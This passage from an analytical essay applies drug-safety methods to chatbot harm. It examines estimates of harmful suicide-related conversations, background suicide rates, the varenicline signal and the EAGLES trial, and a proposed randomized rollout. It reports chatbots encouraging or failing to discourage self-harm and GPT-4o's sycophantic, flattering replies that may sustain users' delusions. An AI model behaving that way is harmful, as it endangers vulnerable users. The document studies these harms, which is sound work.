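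*Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* found severe masking in American reports of bone death. Its 34 control drugs should have had RORs of about 1, but their median was 0.16. Removing reports on two heavily reported groups of drugs, one of which had been the subject of lawsuits, raised the median to 0.38. According to *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*, serious masking is uncommon in large databases and mainly affects rarely reported events. But AIID had only 1,460 incidents in total when Mengesha and colleagues wrote, so a single widely used chatbot could easily dominate a category.

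A ratio can also mislead because of who uses the product. *OpenVigil FDA*, which describes a tool for searching American drug reports, shows a signal suggesting that the antidepressant paroxetine causes depression. The likely explanations are that some people entered the reason for treatment as the side effect, the drug sometimes failed, and its users were already vulnerable. Distressed people also turn to chatbots, so a companion app that attracts lonely users will probably have a high share of reports about suicidal thoughts, however it replies to them.

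### Did chatbots become more dangerous in 2025?

Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure both harm and exposure, and compared 2024 with 2025. They looked at conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and asked in how many the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID incidents | 2 | 12 |
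| Harms counted in those incidents | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Matching AIM incidents | 8 | 77 |
| Individual AIM cases after cleaning | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The first four rows show that the raw counts mean little. Of the 12 matches in the AI Incident Database (AIID) in 2025, six concerned individuals, three were safety tests and three were composite reports. Two of the composites account for almost all of the increase in the harm count. One, which appears to be AIID's *Incident 1253*, is based on OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. That estimate covers people who needed a good reply, whether or not they received one, so it measures exposure and should not be included in a count of harm.

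Many of the 77 AIM matches were duplicates or composites. After Mengesha and colleagues removed them, three cases remained, with four harms between them because one was a murder-suicide. A rise from one case to three is too small to establish a trend.

They therefore built their main estimates from other sources, in three steps:

1. They took published figures for ChatGPT's weekly users, scaled them up to cover other chatbots and kept the American share. This gave about 34 million weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
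2. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week, as OpenAI had estimated for ChatGPT.
3. They used OpenAI's own tests to estimate how often the replies were undesirable: 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

On these estimates, harmful conversations increased by two-thirds while relevant conversations tripled, so the average conversation became safer. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating". When they allowed for uncertainty, their model gave that label a weight of 58.6%, compared with 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating".

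### How far to trust the falling rate

The fall from 0.60 to 0.33 comes almost entirely from the third step. The rate for 2024 is 0.60 because Mengesha and colleagues assumed that 60% of replies were undesirable throughout that year. Better user figures would change the totals but not that rate. The result therefore depends on a company's tests of its own models, and nobody observed the rate in real conversations.

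Those tests used "challenging" conversations, so the failure rate in ordinary ones was probably lower. The 60% figure also comes from GPT-4o, which did not exist in the first months of 2024. And Mengesha and colleagues applied ChatGPT's results to every chatbot, although ChatGPT's share of users was shrinking and companion apps popular with teenagers may behave differently. If a third of the conversations in 2025 had been with chatbots whose failure rate stayed at 60%, the overall rate would have been about 42% instead of 33%, which is a smaller improvement.

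The estimate's constant 0.15% rate is another weakness. OpenAI published that figure in October 2025, and people may have been less willing to discuss suicide with a chatbot in early 2024, in which case exposure grew even faster than the estimate suggests. The figure also counts only users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so it leaves out others who seek support.

Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that annual totals can hide changes within a year, and theirs do for 2025. Their assumptions imply about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15% × 60%) and about 29,000 in December 2025 (243 million × 0.15% × 8%). The weekly number must have climbed steeply until the summer of 2025 and then dropped back to about where it began. On its own, the increase in the annual total from 2.4 to 4 million gives the wrong impression of how the year ended.

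The weights are rough too. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harmful conversations from the exposure estimate, but their simulation varied the two independently. An error in user numbers would affect both in the same direction and mostly cancel out in the rate, so the simulation overstates the uncertainty implied by the assumptions. But it accounts for the possibility that OpenAI's tests are a poor guide to real conversations only if the analyst includes that doubt in the margins of error.

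Even a perfect estimate would count bad replies, not injured people. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a harm this private requires surveys and company data instead of incident reports.

### How many deaths would happen anyway

Any product with enough users will have users who die by suicide. UN News (2025) gives the World Health Organization's global rate for 2021 as 8.9 suicides per 100,000 people. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If those users died by suicide at the global rate, the expected number would be:

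1,200,000,000 × 8.9 / 100,000 = 106,800 a year

Even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, about 2,000 people who had recently used it would die by suicide each week, or about 290 a day. Someone's use of ChatGPT in the week of their death is therefore very weak evidence that it contributed.

The true figure depends on where the users live. It would be 48,000 at the Eastern Mediterranean rate of 4.0 per 100,000, and 138,000 at the African rate of 11.5. The global rate also includes small children, who rarely die by suicide and seldom use ChatGPT, so a population of teenagers and adults should have a higher rate. IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) notes that the rate is age-standardised, meaning it is adjusted to a standard mix of ages. A careful analyst would apply separate rates for each country, age group and sex. In October, WHO (2026)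 extended its health estimates to 2023, so anyone repeating the calculation should use the newer figures.

Vaccine safety researchers can compare observed cases with an expected number like this when they know the background rate and how many people had the vaccine. For chatbots, the observed number is missing. Hardly any of these deaths would ever be reported to an incident database, so the fact that the databases contain only a tiny fraction of 106,800 deaths does not mean that ChatGPT prevents suicide. A proper comparison would need something like a link between consenting users' accounts and death registers.

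National statistics are too coarse for this purpose. KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026) reports that American suicides fell from 2022 to 2024, while chatbot use was spreading, and then rose by nearly 250 in 2025. Neither change is much evidence of what chatbots do. Suicides with firearms rose in 2025 while those by other means fell, and a few hundred deaths caused or prevented by chatbots could easily go unnoticed among all the other influences on the total.

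### Varenicline, a signal that mostly faded

Varenicline, sold in the United States as Chantix, helps people stop smoking. After it went on sale, the FDA received reports of serious changes in patients' mood and behaviour. In 2009 the agency required boxed warnings for varenicline and for bupropion, another stop-smoking drug. Drug Topics reports that the decision also drew on clinical trials and published research.

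In *Suicidal Behavior and Depression in Smoking Cessation Treatments*, Moore, Furberg and colleagues (2011) then ran a disproportionality analysis on serious American reports. Depression or suicidal behaviour appeared in 2,925 of 9,575 reports on varenicline (31%) and in 95 of 1,917 on nicotine replacement products such as patches (5%). The ROR was 8.4, with an interval from 6.8 to 10.4.

The researchers concluded that varenicline was unsuitable as a first choice. They had left out reports linked to legal claims, which were likely to be duplicates, and checked whether other medicines could explain the result. They had also compared reports of headache and pain, which should not have differed between the stop-smoking drugs, and found no significant difference. But that comparison cannot detect the effect of publicity about one drug and one kind of event, such as a boxed warning about suicidal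 behaviour.

The FDA had also ordered the manufacturers to run a large trial, known as EAGLES. *Neuropsychiatric safety and efficacy of varenicline, bupropion, and nicotine patch in smokers* (Anthenelli, Benowitz and colleagues, 2016) reports that 140 centres in 16 countries enrolled 8,144 smokers, about half of whom had a stable psychiatric disorder. The researchers randomly assigned them to varenicline, bupropion, a nicotine patch or placebo for 12 weeks and followed them for another 12. Neither participants nor staff knew who was receiving which treatment, and staff asked everyone about psychiatric symptoms instead of waiting for reports. The main safety measure was how many participants had moderate or severe psychiatric events.

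| Smokers | Varenicline | Placebo | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No psychiatric disorder | 13 of 990 (1.3%) | 24 of 999 (2.4%) | −1.28 (−2.40 to −0.15) |
| Psychiatric disorder | 67 of 1,026 (6.5%) | 50 of 1,015 (4.9%) | +1.59 (−0.42 to 3.59) |

Smokers without a disorder had fewer events on varenicline than on placebo. Smokers with a disorder had slightly more on varenicline, but the difference could have been due to chance. Varenicline also helped more people stop smoking than any other treatment did.

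In December 2016 the FDA removed the boxed warning about these effects from varenicline. FDA (2016) said that the risk was lower than it had suspected but still present, especially in people with a history of mental illness. This caution seems justified. The manufacturers, Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, paid for the trial, which excluded people at high risk of suicide and was too small to settle the question of suicidal thoughts. *Nicotine receptor partial agonists for smoking cessation*, a later review, combined two studies and found suicidal thoughts five times as common on varenicline as on nicotine replacement, but the interval around that ratio ran from 0.87 to 28.77.

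The reports gave the FDA good reason to order a trial, but it would have been a mistake to treat 8.4 as the size of the danger. Anthenelli and colleagues point out that fear of psychiatric effects made some doctors and smokers avoid effective treatment, and smoking kills many people. Exaggerated alarm about chatbots could also do harm by driving away people who benefit from them.

A trial like EAGLES would not work for chatbot-associated psychosis. If a chatbot caused psychosis in one user in 10,000, a group of 4,000 users would probably include no such cases. Researchers also could not ethically assign people to a chatbot they expected to make them ill. Chatbot companies, however, can compare millions of users when they change a model.

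### What the cluster around GPT-4o can show

Many of the best-known cases involve GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's main model from May 2024 to August 2025. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model noticeably more flattering, and began withdrawing it three days later. A New York Times article filed under Incident 1253 described a company that turns a dial on its product and "inadvertently destabilizes some of [its users'] minds".

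The timing of cases cannot show on its own that GPT-4o was riskier than earlier versions, because ChatGPT use was growing so fast. In the Vanderbilt study, clinicians documented 24 of 28 cases (86%) after GPT-4o's release. Mengesha and colleagues cite 140 million weekly ChatGPT users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. If growth was steady between those dates, about 92% of all use in those two years came after the release. Most cases would therefore have appeared after it even if every version had been equally risky.

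The April update cannot explain all the cases either. Allan Brooks began his conversation about mathematics on 6 May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update. Any sycophancy that contributed to his beliefs came from GPT-4o without it.

The cluster still deserves investigation, because agreeing replies could plausibly help to sustain delusional conversations, and there is some evidence from chat logs that they do. To test whether GPT-4o was worse than other versions, researchers would need to compare users of different versions of the same product over the same period.

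Incident reports could provide a first, rough comparison. An analyst could put GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the rows of a two-by-two table and see whether psychosis makes up a larger share of the reports on GPT-4o. This requires the form's field for model version. The accounts that Morrin and colleagues used would not be enough, because relatives chose from a list of products, such as ChatGPT and Replika, that did not distinguish between versions. Lawsuits and news stories often appear months after the harm, which will make the newest model seem safer at first, so the analyst should compare reports received within the same number of months after each release. Privacy complaints could serve the same purpose as headaches did for varenicline, since sycophancy should not affect them.

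The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 offers a better comparison, because only paying customers could go back to GPT-4o. But those who went back were probably more attached to GPT-4o than those who didn't, so any difference in harm might reflect the people rather than the model.

Random assignment would solve this problem. When a company is ready to release a less sycophantic version, it could give it to a random half of users first and to the rest a few weeks later. Everyone would get the version the company believed was safer, and the delay would allow a fair comparison. Suppose each group had a million users, and 700 of those on the old version showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week, in line with OpenAI's published rate. If the new version reduced that number by a fifth, to 560, the difference of 140 would be about four times its standard error of 35, and so very unlikely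 to be due to chance.

The company would have to use the same detector for both groups and apply it only to the users' messages, because a flattering reply alone could trigger the detector. People may also confide less in a less warm chatbot without being healthier, so researchers should survey some users in both groups and, with consent, check hospital records. They should also count distress caused by the switch, since many users grieved when GPT-4o disappeared. If both groups had the same rate of harm, GPT-4o's popularity would be a more likely explanation for the cluster than its sycophancy.
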